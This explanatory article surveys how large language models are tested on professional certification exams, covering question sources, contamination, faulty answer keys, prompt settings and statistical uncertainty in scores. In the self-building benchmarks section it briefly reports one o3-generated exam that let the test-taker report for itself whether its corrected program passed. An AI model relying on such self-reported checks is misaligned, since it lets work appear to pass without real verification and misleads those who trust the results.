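# Testing Large Language Models on Professional Certification Exams: Question Sets, Contamination and the Grading of Written Explanations

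## What are professional exams, and how is a language model tested on one?

A professional exam is a test that people take to enter an occupation or to earn a title within it. Lawyers sit the bar exam, doctors sit medical licensing exams, and accountants, financial analysts and computer security specialists have exams of their own. Since 2022 researchers have also given these exams to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting what comes next. The exams suit researchers because experts write the questions, official answers usually exist, and a model's score can be compared with the results of human candidates.

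### What a pass certifies

A licence is the government permission a person must have to work in an occupation. A certificate usually comes from a professional body, is voluntary, and marks a more advanced level. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) note many exceptions to this rule in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*: teachers often need a certificate before they may teach, and some certificates in the technology industry show only that the holder has mastered a product. Both credentials serve to protect the public, and both show that the holder has at least the minimum competence the work requires.

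The exam is normally one requirement among several. Licensing bodies also require a course of education, often supervised experience, and, in law, a character check. *The Role of Licensure Tests*, by the measurement specialist Michael Kane (The Bar Examiner, 2005), compares what schools and exams can assess. A professional school observes a student for years and can set a project that takes months, but standards differ between schools and even within one. An exam lasts a few hours or days and tests fewer skills, but every candidate faces comparable tasks under the same conditions. Kane concludes that the two together give a stronger assurance than either alone. A newly licensed doctor or lawyer also takes on a legal duty of care towards patients or clients. A language model that passes the exam has met only the exam requirement. For some certificates the exam is nearly the only requirement,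 since many, as Margolis and colleagues note, require no education or experience.

Watching candidates at work can be an unreliable way to test them. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) spent three years trying to build a reliable bedside exam for medical students, but Kane recounts that two observers who each saw the same student with a different patient agreed no more often than chance would predict. Licensing bodies therefore test particular abilities that practice demands, such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, and infer from these that a candidate is ready. That inference is hard to check against later careers because candidates who fail never get to practise.

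Some exams also rank candidates. On the Polish final exam for medical graduates, 56% is a pass, but places in specialist training depend on rank, so most candidates aim for about 90%, according to *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026). A model that scores 60% on that exam passes, but is still far below the score most candidates aim for.

### The common formats

Test makers call one separately scored question an *item*. Certification exams rely heavily on multiple-choice items because a machine can score them. An invented example from accounting:

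> A company buys a machine for $50,000. It expects to use the machine for five years and then to sell it for $10,000. What is the yearly depreciation by the straight-line method?
>
> A. $8,000
> B. $10,000
> C. $12,000
> D. $20,000

The *answer key*, the list of answers that count as correct, has A here, because the machine loses $40,000 of value over five years. The wrong options, called *distractors*, have to look plausible. A candidate who forgets the resale price gets B, one who adds it instead of subtracting it gets C, and one who uses another method of depreciation gets D. Distractors need not be entirely wrong. In the medical items that NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) recommends, the candidate picks the most likely diagnosis from a list in which the other diseases are possible but less likely.

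In a second format several items share one case description, a *vignette*:

> A retired teacher has $600,000 invested, 80% in shares and 20% in cash. She withdraws $30,000 a year, and says she would sell everything if the portfolio lost more than 20% of its value.
>
> 1. What share of the portfolio does she withdraw each year? A. 3% B. 5% C. 8%
> 2. Shares fall by 30%. How much does the portfolio lose? A. 20% B. 24% C. 30%
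> 3. Which share of stocks would keep that loss within her limit? A. 60% B. 70% C. 80%

The answer key is B, B, A. According to CFA Institute, Level II of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam consists entirely of such sets, with 22 vignettes and 88 items. The use of "vignette" varies a little between professions, and NBME also uses the word for a case that belongs to a single item.

A *constructed response* is an answer that the candidate writes, from one line to a full essay:

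> A doctor prescribes amoxicillin for a patient with a severe allergy to penicillin. Should the pharmacist dispense it? Give one reason. (2 points)

Here the examiner needs a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points. This one might give one point for "no" and another for explaining that amoxicillin is a penicillin. In the essay half of the CFA Level III exam, a correct number alone earns full credit for a calculation, and a candidate who gets the number wrong may earn partial credit by showing the steps. According to CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level III exam*, when a question asks for two reasons, graders also read only the first two. This matters for language models because they tend to offer more than the question requires.

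The drafting task comes closest to a day at work:

> A client's former landlord refuses to return her $2,000 deposit. The file contains the lease, the landlord's letter, notes of an interview with the client and her photographs of the flat. The library contains the state's statute on deposits and two court decisions. Draft a letter of at most one page that demands the deposit and gives the legal grounds.

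The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the bar exam for most American states. Its new exam, which began in July 2026, has 120 separate multiple-choice questions worth 49% of the score, six question sets on shared scenarios worth 21%, and three performance tasks of about an hour each worth 30%, according to the *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025). *NextGen UBE Performance Tasks* explains that NCBE deliberately puts irrelevant facts in the task file and that some facts may be ambiguous or in conflict. Two people grade every written response against a common rubric.

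### A test from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would pass the accounting exam from which the depreciation item comes.

The researcher first obtains questions, either from official past papers or from a *mock exam*, a practice exam that imitates the real one and usually comes from a preparation company. Both circulate on the web, and developers train their models on web text. This creates a risk of *contamination*, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data, which means a high score may reflect memory rather than skill (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Using an exam that took place after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data includes little or no material, reduces that risk.

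Next, researchers have to convert the questions to plain text. Exam papers usually come as PDF files, and software that extracts the text can scramble a table, drop a figure or attach an answer option to the wrong question. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) therefore checked all 321 items in *JFinBench*, their test set from six Japanese finance exams, against the printed page by eye.

The researcher then writes the prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains the item and instructions, such as to end the answer with a single letter. In a *closed-book* test, the model has no documents, web search or other tools. A careless prompt can lower the model's score. For example, if a tax item has no date, the model may apply an outdated rate.

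Models rarely reply with only a letter. The reply may run to several paragraphs, and a program has to find the final answer in it. If the program looks for the letter A but the reply ends with the text of that option, "$8,000 a year", the program marks a correct answer wrong.

For a multiple-choice item, the program compares the model's letter with the answer key. Answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compared two sources of answers to Spain's exam for specialist medical training and found that they disagreed on 43 of 773 items, 30 of them from a single year.

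Written answers need a grader with a rubric or a *reference answer*, a sample solution for comparison. Researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. An LLM judge is much cheaper than a panel of accountants, but it may prefer a longer answer to a better one. Türkoğlu lists this fault among the things to check.

Adding up the points is not always simple. A plain average over all items would give the three long tasks of the new bar exam almost no weight, although they make up 30% of a human candidate's score.

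Finally, the researcher compares the total with the *pass mark*, the lowest passing score. Bar examiners report results on a scale from 500 to 750, and each state or other jurisdiction sets its own pass mark on that scale, so the researcher cannot tell whether a model has passed from the raw percentage of correct answers alone.

### The surveys of 2023 and the objection to them

Early surveys covered a wide range of subjects. In *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (May 2023), Noever and Ciolino assembled 1,149 tests with 6,137 multiple-choice questions to find out what an employer would do with ChatGPT's résumé. Most were practice exams for computing certificates, but the collection also covered nursing, teaching, financial advice and wine. They told the model that it was an expert in the relevant certificate, gave it no worked examples, and counted more than 70% correct as a pass.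 GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, passed 39% of the tests. Its successor, GPT-3.5, did better and scored 100% on the test for Offensive Security Certified Professional, a qualification for people who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses.

A pass on any single certificate means little, because the collection has about five items per test. NBME advises that a score typically needs 100 or more items to come out much the same on a second attempt. The pass mark is 70%, so a model passes a five-item test with four correct answers. A model that can answer 60% of the questions in a field would do that by chance about one time in three, but with 100 items it would clear the 70% mark less than one time in fifty. The totals over thousands of items can still show that one model is better than another. The format also differs from some of the real exams. Candidates for the Offensive Security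 certificate spend almost 24 hours attacking live machines and then write a report, and sommelier candidates have to taste wine.

A follow-up in December, *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* (2023), kept the 1,149 tests and added more than forty on flying and aircraft maintenance. It tested eight models, again using only multiple-choice questions.

Public attention had meanwhile turned to GPT-4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 with a list of exam results. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* called the results eye-popping. They included a simulated bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers". An MIT researcher later disputed that ranking, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*

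In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to testing language models on professional exams. They suspected contamination because of GPT-4's results on dated programming contest problems. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. They could not run the same check on the professional exams because they had no clean way to sort those questions by date.

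Narayanan and Kapoor's larger complaint concerns *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. It applies even to questions that no model has seen. A lawyer's daily work is different from answering bar exam questions. The exams test knowledge of the subject more than practical skill, since knowledge is easier to test, and language models are best at knowledge. A model has also been trained on so many similar questions that it may get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs, so the same score need not indicate the same ability. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed studying professionals who use AI tools in their work instead.

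Researchers can now test models on exams newer than the models' reported knowledge cutoffs, and the best models still do very well, so memorised questions probably don't explain most of their success. New questions don't resolve the complaint about construct validity, that exams test mostly knowledge. Kane's account of licensing gives this complaint some support, because even human candidates were never supposed to be judged on the exam alone. But the complaint is weaker than it was in 2023, because half the score of the new bar exam now comes from scenarios and drafting. Researchers have also begun to study construct validity directly, for example in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026).

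In late 2026, the best models score above 90% on many professional exams. In the closed-book test by Sugiura and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 93.6%, though neither reached 80% on the exam for tax accountants.

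## Where do the questions come from, and how are they turned into a test set?

When the best models score within two or three points of each other, a few faulty questions can change which one ranks first. The ranking can therefore depend on where researchers get their questions and how they prepare them.

### Sources of questions

| Source | Cost to the researcher | Who holds the rights | Closeness to the real exam | Exposure on the web |
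|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official past papers | Usually free where they exist | Exam body or state | Identical | High, often with answers |
| Official practice packs | Free or a fee | Exam body | Close | High if free, lower if sold |
| Mock exams from preparation companies | Often a fee | The company | Varies | Moderate, since copies circulate |
| Questions that users post online | Free | Often the exam body | Uncertain | Complete |
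| New questions by experts | Many hours of skilled work | Writer or whoever commissions the work | Depends on the writer | None before publication |
| Questions generated by models | Low, apart from checking | Often unclear | Uncertain | None at first, but may echo public text |

Many certification bodies reuse their questions from one sitting to the next and therefore never release past papers. Others publish them, as Spain does with its exam for specialist medical training. Past papers contain the real exam questions, but publishing them risks contamination.

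Where no past papers exist, an official practice pack is usually the closest substitute. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies data protection specialists, sells sample exams to candidates. For *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) bought four of these in April 2025, on US privacy law, privacy management, privacy technology and AI governance. They dropped one question that required putting items in order and gave the other 369 to ten models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 92.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91.3%.

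IAPP wrote the questions and the answer key, so the material is about as good as a researcher can get without the real exam. The reporting of the results is less reliable. Witherspoon and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 81 of 90 questions correctly on the technology exam, but their counts by topic add up to 67, and there are similar gaps for the other nine models. They also conclude that DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on all four exams, but their table lists its score on US privacy law as 86.7%.

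The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) publishes free sample exams with answers. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) tested 60 models on 30 of these exams, with 1,171 questions in all. Only the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached the 65% pass mark on every exam. That version of GPT-5 narrowly passed the exam for testers in the gambling industry with 67.5%, while a slightly different version failed it with 64.2%. Since anyone can download the exams, the models' training data may well include them. The passes on the three expert-level exams are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the real exams include essay questions, which Ul Haq and Cabot left out.

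Studies of the CFA exam often rely on mock exams. Researchers can rarely check how well these match the real exam, because the real questions are secret. Preparation companies may also forbid researchers to republish their questions. In *FINEXAM-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) used preparation material for the CFA and Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exams, and excluded all official questions. They published 5,110 of their 10,198 items, all from mock and practice exams whose terms allow academic redistribution, and held out the other 5,088 for a public leaderboard.

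Some candidates for computing certificates post exam questions and answers on sites such as ExamTopics. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 questions from such sites and reviewed the answer keys by hand. For legal reasons, they share the questions only with qualified researchers, on request. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues had put online the questions they scraped for an earlier study from the same institute, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*.

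CyberCertBench tested models from 2025 or earlier. The best scored 80% or more on exams from Cisco, which makes network equipment, but no model scored above 62.4% on exams about configuring products from Fortinet, which makes firewalls. Keppler and colleagues conclude that models lack vendor-specific knowledge. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the drop, because users are most likely to post wrong answers where few people know the right ones. The paper doesn't report how many keys the review corrected. Users also tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising, so the sample is probably not typical of the exams.

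Experts can also write new questions. They wrote all 3,668 questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge about biological, chemical and computer security, according to the Cisco study by Keppler and colleagues. No model can have seen such questions before publication. But each question needs a writer who can come up with plausible wrong answers and a second expert to check the answer key. Researchers also don't know at first how hard a new question is. Exam boards find out by placing unscored questions in real exams, which researchers cannot do.

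Having a model write the questions costs much less than having people write them, but the questions may only test what that model could already answer. GPT-4 wrote SecQA's 210 questions from a computer security textbook and also scored 98% on them.

In *Self-building benchmarks* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper by del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, a model writes the exam, the answer key and the program that scores the answers. The exams cover workplace tasks, such as computing the tax a client owes, rather than professional certificates. From 2,058 tasks in finance, management and computing, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler kept the 149 that need only text and data.

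The model that generated each exam also judged whether it made sense, and the model's answer key had to score at least 99% when graded by the model's own scoring program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%. One of o3's rejected exams asked programmers to correct a program and then report for themselves whether it passed. The check on the answer key is weak because it shows only that the key and the scoring program agree, and both may contain the same mistake.

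Thirteen models then took the exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had written more of them than any other model, had the highest median score, 79.4%. GPT-4o had a median of zero, mostly because it often explained how to do the task without submitting an answer in the required format. Claude's score depended heavily on which model had written the questions. On the 13 tasks for which all three generators had produced valid exams, it averaged 26% on o3's exams, 54% on its own and 72% on Gemini's. o3 did much better than the other two on the exams it had written, but Claude and Gemini had no such advantage on theirs. No professionals took the exams for comparison, and no experts reviewed a random sample, so it is hard to say whether 79% is a good score.

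### From a collection to a test set

Lin and colleagues built FinExam-10K from 15,199 records. They dropped 1,484 that lacked a usable explanation of the answer, removed 3,370 while cleaning the text and deleting duplicates, and set aside 147 constructed-response items from CFA Level III. The remaining 10,198 items are all multiple-choice, with three options for the CFA exam and four for the FRM exam.

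Exam bodies usually publish how much each topic counts, and a test set should have the same mix. Suppose an accounting exam is 40% tax and 60% auditing, but the researcher's collection is 80% tax. A model that answers 95% of the tax items and 70% of the auditing items scores 90% on the collection but would score 80% on the exam. The researcher can draw items in the published proportions, or multiply the accuracy on each topic by the topic's weight and add up the results. The second method uses every item, but the accuracy figures for topics with few items are unreliable. IAPP's sample exam on US privacy law has only six questions on government access to data, so one answer changes the score for that topic by 17 points.

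FinExam-10K keeps the mix of exams in its preparation material. CFA Level I supplies 47% of the items and Level III only 6%. The dataset excludes items that came without an explanation, which removed a third of the FRM records but almost none of the CFA ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models that Lin and colleagues tested, scored 85.29% overall, but would score 83.1% if the five exams counted equally.

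Duplicates are common in such material. Cleaning reduced the CFA Level I collection from 7,470 items to 4,763. A duplicated question counts twice in the average, and if one copy is public, a second copy in the held-out set is no longer secret. Exact text matching finds only identical items, so it misses a copy with a changed name or number.

### Missing tables and split vignettes

A test set usually stores each item as a separate record. When several items share a vignette, each record needs the case description, but in FinExam-10K it was often missing. In the third item of the retired teacher vignette from the previous section, the candidate has to choose which share of stocks "would keep that loss within her limit". Without the description and the preceding item, a reader doesn't know the loss or the limit and can't answer. Tables and charts can go missing in the same way.

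Lin and colleagues restored lost material where they could find it and did not guess at the rest. They then checked 90 items by hand and used the results to calibrate a labelling procedure, whose labels matched theirs on 88 of the 90. They flagged 2,573 items, a quarter of the set, as incomplete, and the other 7,625 contain everything a reader needs.

On those complete items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.96%. The change is largest for CFA Level II, the vignette-based exam, where Gemini scored 71.74% on all items and 93.94% on the complete ones, so most of its apparent weakness came from missing text. A model still picks an option when it lacks the facts, and the totals imply that Gemini got about 54% of the incomplete items right, compared with 25% to 33% for pure guessing. Some of these items probably contain enough clues for a good guess, and some may also have been in Gemini's training data.

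The missing text also reverses the comparison between the public and held-out halves of the set. Only 67% of the public items are complete, against 83% of the held-out ones. All 17 models scored lower on the public half when every item was counted, by 4.6 points on average, but higher when only complete items were counted, by 2.2 points.

Dropping every item with an image avoids part of the problem but changes the exam. Keppler and colleagues left such items out of CyberCertBench, although Cisco's exams include network diagrams and the earlier Cisco study had tested 85 image items separately. Ul Haq and Cabot kept 31 items with images and chose only models that can process images.

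### Checking the key

Four people with training in finance reviewed FinExam-10K. First, three outside reviewers divided the items by exam and checked each question, its options, its answer key and its explanation. Then the lead curator, one of the authors, went through all 10,198 items again and merged the corrections. At three minutes per item, each pass would take about 510 hours. The reviewers accepted 95.4% of the items without substantive change and corrected 36 keys, or 0.35%.

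It is hard to know whether that low rate means the sources were clean or the review missed errors. The reviewer for CFA Levels II and III had passed Level II and was preparing for Level III. The FRM reviewer had passed Part I and was preparing for Part II. The lead curator had passed only CFA Level I. So no reviewer reported having passed CFA Level III or FRM Part II, which together supplied 1,568 items. The reviewers could also see the answer key, and it is easier to agree with a printed answer than to notice that it is wrong. A stricter review would have them solve each item before seeing the key.

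If 5% of the keys in a test set are wrong, a perfect candidate, who answers every question correctly, scores only 95%. The 36 wrong keys in FinExam-10K would have lowered a perfect candidate's score only to 99.65%. The 43 disputed items out of 773 in Spain's specialist medical exam matter more. If one of the two answer sources were wrong on all 43, a perfect candidate would score 94.4% by its key. Such a key would hide further progress by the best models, and a model that had memorised the faulty answers could beat one that knew more medicine.

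In a small question set, the answer key for a single question can decide whether a model passes. CyberCertBench has 53 items on IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Keppler and colleagues assumed a pass mark of 80%, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it, with 43 correct answers (81%). One fewer would have given it 79%.

Official answer keys can be doubtful too. All 60 models that Ul Haq and Cabot tested missed the same 15 ISTQB items. One asks for a typical input device for games, with a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick as the options. The official answer is the touch screen, though a joystick seems at least as good. If all 15 official answers were wrong, a candidate who answered every item correctly would score 98.7% over the whole collection.

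Answers go out of date, especially in tax and law. ISTQB, for example, justifies the touch screen partly by its use in PDAs, the pocket organisers that smartphones replaced. Researchers therefore need to record which edition of the law, standard or syllabus each item assumes, so that they can state it in the prompt or drop the item. The collection that Ul Haq and Cabot used includes the 2012 version of the exam for test managers alongside the current one, and a model that has learned the new syllabus may lose points on the old exam for giving up-to-date answers. Answers also depend on the country. Witherspoon and colleagues told the models to use their knowledge of US privacy laws, but the first example they gave was the GDPR, a European Union law.

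### What counts as a hard question

Lin and colleagues also sorted their items by difficulty. They had no results from human candidates, so they used the answers of the 17 models. They ran seven of these on their own machines ("local" models) and reached the other ten through online services ("API" models). For each item they computed a score *s*:

*s* = ½ × (API models that answer correctly ÷ 10 + local models that answer correctly ÷ 7)

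The formula weights the two groups equally despite their different sizes. An item is easy if *s* is at least 2/3, hard if *s* is at most 1/3, and medium otherwise. For example, if six of the API models and none of the local models answer an item correctly, *s* is 0.3 and the item is hard. In total, 6,578 items are easy, 2,183 are medium and 1,437 are hard.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the hard items, at 34.68%. Hard items are defined as those that most models miss, which forces this score down. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy on these items cannot exceed 33.3%. When Lin and colleagues report a model's result on hard items, they leave that model's own answers out of the formula. This removes the most direct circularity, but models tend to fail on the same questions, so the score stays low. Measuring how models do on questions that people find hard would require results from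 people.

Missing text lowers the figure further, since 74% of the hard items are incomplete. On the 372 complete ones, Gemini scored 54.57%. Fourteen of the 17 models scored below the 30.4% expected from random guessing on these.

Keppler and colleagues selected hard questions in a similar way. They removed every item that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, which cut the set from 437 items to 220. The score of Ministral 3B, one of the three small models, fell from 62% to 18%. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the selection, fell far less.

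Selecting items that models miss also selects items whose keys are still wrong, because a model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 0.5% of the keys in the complete part of FinExam-10K, or 38 items, are still wrong. If all 38 ended up in the hard group, they would make up a tenth of its 372 complete items. A third review of the keys could start with the 47 of those 372 items that all 17 models missed.

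## How is a model's score produced, and when does it count as a pass?

How a researcher puts the questions to the model can change its score by several points, and chance can change it further on a short exam. Whether the score counts as a pass depends on the pass mark, which exam bodies set for people and do not always publish.

### Settings of a run

A prompt can change a model's score even if it gives away no answers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gave GPT-4 the same 200 multiple-choice bar exam questions with two prompts. The bare prompt said only "Please answer the following question". The detailed one told the model to respond as if it were taking the bar exam, prescribed an answer format, and included several sample questions with explanations. GPT-4 answered 70.9% correctly with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the detailed one. Among first-time test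 takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

Researchers also choose whether to ask for the answer alone or to tell the model to think step by step first (*chain-of-thought* prompting). Newer *reasoning models* write out intermediate steps whether or not the prompt asks for them, and many let the user choose how much effort to spend. More reasoning does not always help. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a study of a small model specialised in Japanese law, two Japanese reasoning models did best at judging single legal statements but failed the 2026 bar exam, which has questions that combine five statements. One of them, Swallow, gave no readable answer to 12% of the exam questions, possibly because its reasoning reached the limit on reply length before it gave an answer.

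Researchers also choose how to count answers that the scoring program cannot read. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 66 right and 22 wrong, with 12 unreadable. It scores 66% if they count the unreadable answers as wrong and 75% if they leave those questions out. Leaving them out is too generous, since a person who leaves a question blank gets no points for it. On the Japanese exam, 12% of the questions are worth about 21 of the 175 points. The two reasoning models scored 92 and 82, and Google's Gemma 4 12B passed with 101, so Swallow may have failed because of its unreadable answers.

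The systems in *XLaw-JP-27B* could retrieve passages from Japanese statutes during the exam, so their scores measure the model and its document collection together. For example, the collection lacked the treaties that make up a sixth of Japan's patent attorney exam. A model that can search the web may also find the exam question together with its answer.

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely word. Temperature seems to matter little for multiple-choice questions. Martínez tried five temperatures from 0 to 1, and GPT-4's accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 76.6%.

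Running the exam several times shows how much a model's score varies by chance. In *Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams*, GPT-4o took an exam for energy management engineers five times and scored between 78 and 83 points, with an average of 80.6. The pass mark was 60, so it passed every time. If the pass mark had been 80, it would have passed some runs and failed others. Reporting only the best of several runs or prompts overstates what the model can do, so reporting the average is fairer.

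### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model answers 45 of 60 items correctly, or 75%. On 60 other items of the same kind it would probably score somewhat higher or lower. The *standard error* estimates how far such a score typically strays from the model's true level:

*SE* = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of items. For a score of 75% on 60 items, it is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. The *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 64% to 86%. If the pass mark is 70%, which falls inside this interval, the result does not show whether the model is good enough to pass. For the same score on 540 items, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 71% to 79%.

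The formula assumes that the items are independent. Items that share a vignette are not, because a model that misreads the case may get several of them wrong. If each vignette has *m* items, and results within a vignette have a correlation of ρ, then the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With six items per vignette and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The variance doubles, so the standard error rises by 41%. Ten such vignettes contain 60 items but measure a score only as precisely as 30 independent items would. A score of 75% on the ten vignettes therefore has a standard error of 7.9 points, and the interval widens to roughly 60% to 90%.

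Repeating the exam does not remove this uncertainty. Martínez ran GPT-4 on the same 200 questions 50 times and reports an average of 75.6%, with a 95% interval from 74.7% to 76.4%. That interval has the width the formula gives for 10,000 independent answers, and it describes GPT-4's average accuracy on those 200 questions. Predicting its score on a new bar exam requires setting *n* to 200, which gives a standard error of 3 points and an interval from about 70% to 82%. Using more questions reduces the standard error. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of frontier models, uses 608 bar exam questions from NCBE, which would give a standard error of 1.7 points at the same accuracy.

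When two models answer the same items, the researcher can compare them item by item. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that, out of 540 items, model A alone is right on 20 and model B alone on 10. A leads by 1.9 points with a standard error of about 1.0, so chance could still explain the lead. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in Chinese law, paired comparisons could not distinguish the top three models.

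Chance matters most when a model's score is near the pass mark. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* covers three sittings of the German medical licensing exam, with a total of 937 questions and a pass mark of 60%. GPT-4 scored 85% and passed all three. GPT-3.5 scored 58% overall but passed one sitting with 61%, and someone who had tested it only on that sitting would have concluded that it passes the exam. A model that can answer 58% of such questions has about a one in four chance of reaching 60% on a single sitting, and a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of three.

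### The CFA exams from 2023 to 2025

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier CFA studies in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*. In 2023, Callanan and colleagues found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, failed Levels I and II. GPT-4 passed Level I with 73% to 74%, depending on the prompt. Its best Level II score was 61.4%, just over the 60% threshold. Patel and colleagues call this score a fail in their text but a pass in their table. In 2024, Mahfouz and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed Levels I and II, but GPT-4o scored only 46.2% on the written questions of Level III. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues found that o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed Level III.

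Patel and colleagues tested nine models on 980 mock exam questions. They used three Level I exams of 180 multiple-choice questions each, two Level II exams of 88 each, and three Level III exams, each with 44 multiple-choice and 44 written questions. The Level I and II questions come from CFA Institute's practice packs, and the Level III exams from AnalystPrep, an exam-preparation company.

Each model took the exams with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one telling it to think step by step. Patel and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, but GPT-5 did not. They report averages over several runs but not the number of runs. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the written answers with AnalystPrep's rubric, and no human examiner checked the grades.

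The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly or, for the written part, the percentage of points earned. The first figure is for direct answers and the second is for step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 58.9 / 64.4 | 43.8 / 48.3 | 54.5 / 52.3 | 44.4 / 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 / 80.9 | 55.7 / 69.9 | 59.8 / 65.9 | 57.8 / 58.1 |
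| GPT-4o | 80.0 / 90.6 | 71.6 / 73.9 | 63.6 / 68.9 | 62.8 / 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.9 / 91.3 | 85.2 / 85.8 | 81.1 / 81.8 | 70.8 / 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.6 / 94.8 | 89.8 / 89.8 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 73.4 / 79.0 |
| Grok 4 | 94.8 / 95.9 | 85.2 / 86.4 | 78.0 / 78.0 | 71.2 / 80.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96.1 / 96.7 | 94.3 / 92.6 | 73.5 / 75.0 | 71.8 / 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7 / 96.1 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 84.1 / 86.4 | 78.2 / 82.8 |
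| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 / 97.0 | 93.2 / 92.0 | 81.8 / 80.3 | 86.6 / 92.0 |

The six newer models passed all three levels. The ranking of the best models is uncertain. On Level II, GPT-5 scored 94.3% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 93.2%, a difference of two questions out of 176. The abstract lists Gemini 3.0 Pro's 97.6% as a Level II score, but it is from Level I.

To pass Level II, a model needed 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. With step-by-step prompting, two of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4, scored around 86% overall but missed 11 of the 24 ethics questions each. Either model would have failed with two more wrong ethics answers.

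Some of the remaining errors may lie in the answer key. Patel and colleagues print a Level I question, on the Modigliani–Miller theorem in economics, that GPT-5 was marked wrong on. Under the theorem's first proposition, a company cannot change its total value by borrowing more if there are no taxes. GPT-5 answered that a rise in the cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The keyed answer was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. GPT-5's objection was that this is the theorem's second proposition, and GPT-5's answer looks at least as defensible as the keyed one.

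Step-by-step prompting helped the older models most. GPT-4 gained 7.6 points on Level I and 14.2 on Level II, enough to turn its Level II fail into a pass. The six newer models already reason before they answer, so the instruction changed their multiple-choice scores by at most 2.3 points, sometimes downward. Their scores on the written questions rose more, by 9.0 points for Grok 4 and 5.4 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, though GPT-5's did not change. Patel and colleagues caution that the automatic grader may simply give longer answers higher scores.

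GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the written questions of Level III, compared with the 46.2% that Mahfouz and colleagues reported using different questions. Patel and colleagues suggest that the newer mock exams and an improved version of GPT-4o explain the difference. The improved version is probably not the main reason, because ChatGPT's written score rose even more between the two studies, from 17.4% to 44.4%, and the newer study used a ChatGPT version from January 2024. On the Level III multiple-choice questions, the two models gained only 5.5 and 8.1 points. Easier written questions or more lenient grading would better explain why the written scores rose so much more.

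Level I scores were far more stable. When answering directly, ChatGPT scored 58.8% in 2023 and 58.9% in the newer study, and GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 73.3%. This is a little surprising, because the share of Level I questions that require a calculation had fallen from 42% to 22% in the meantime.

### Where pass marks come from

Exam bodies commonly set a pass mark by asking experts what a barely competent candidate would know. In the *Angoff method*, each expert on a panel estimates, for every question, the probability that such a candidate would answer it correctly. If the panel's average estimates for a three-question exam are 90%, 60% and 45%, the barely competent candidate is expected to score 1.95 of the 3 points, so the pass mark is 65%.

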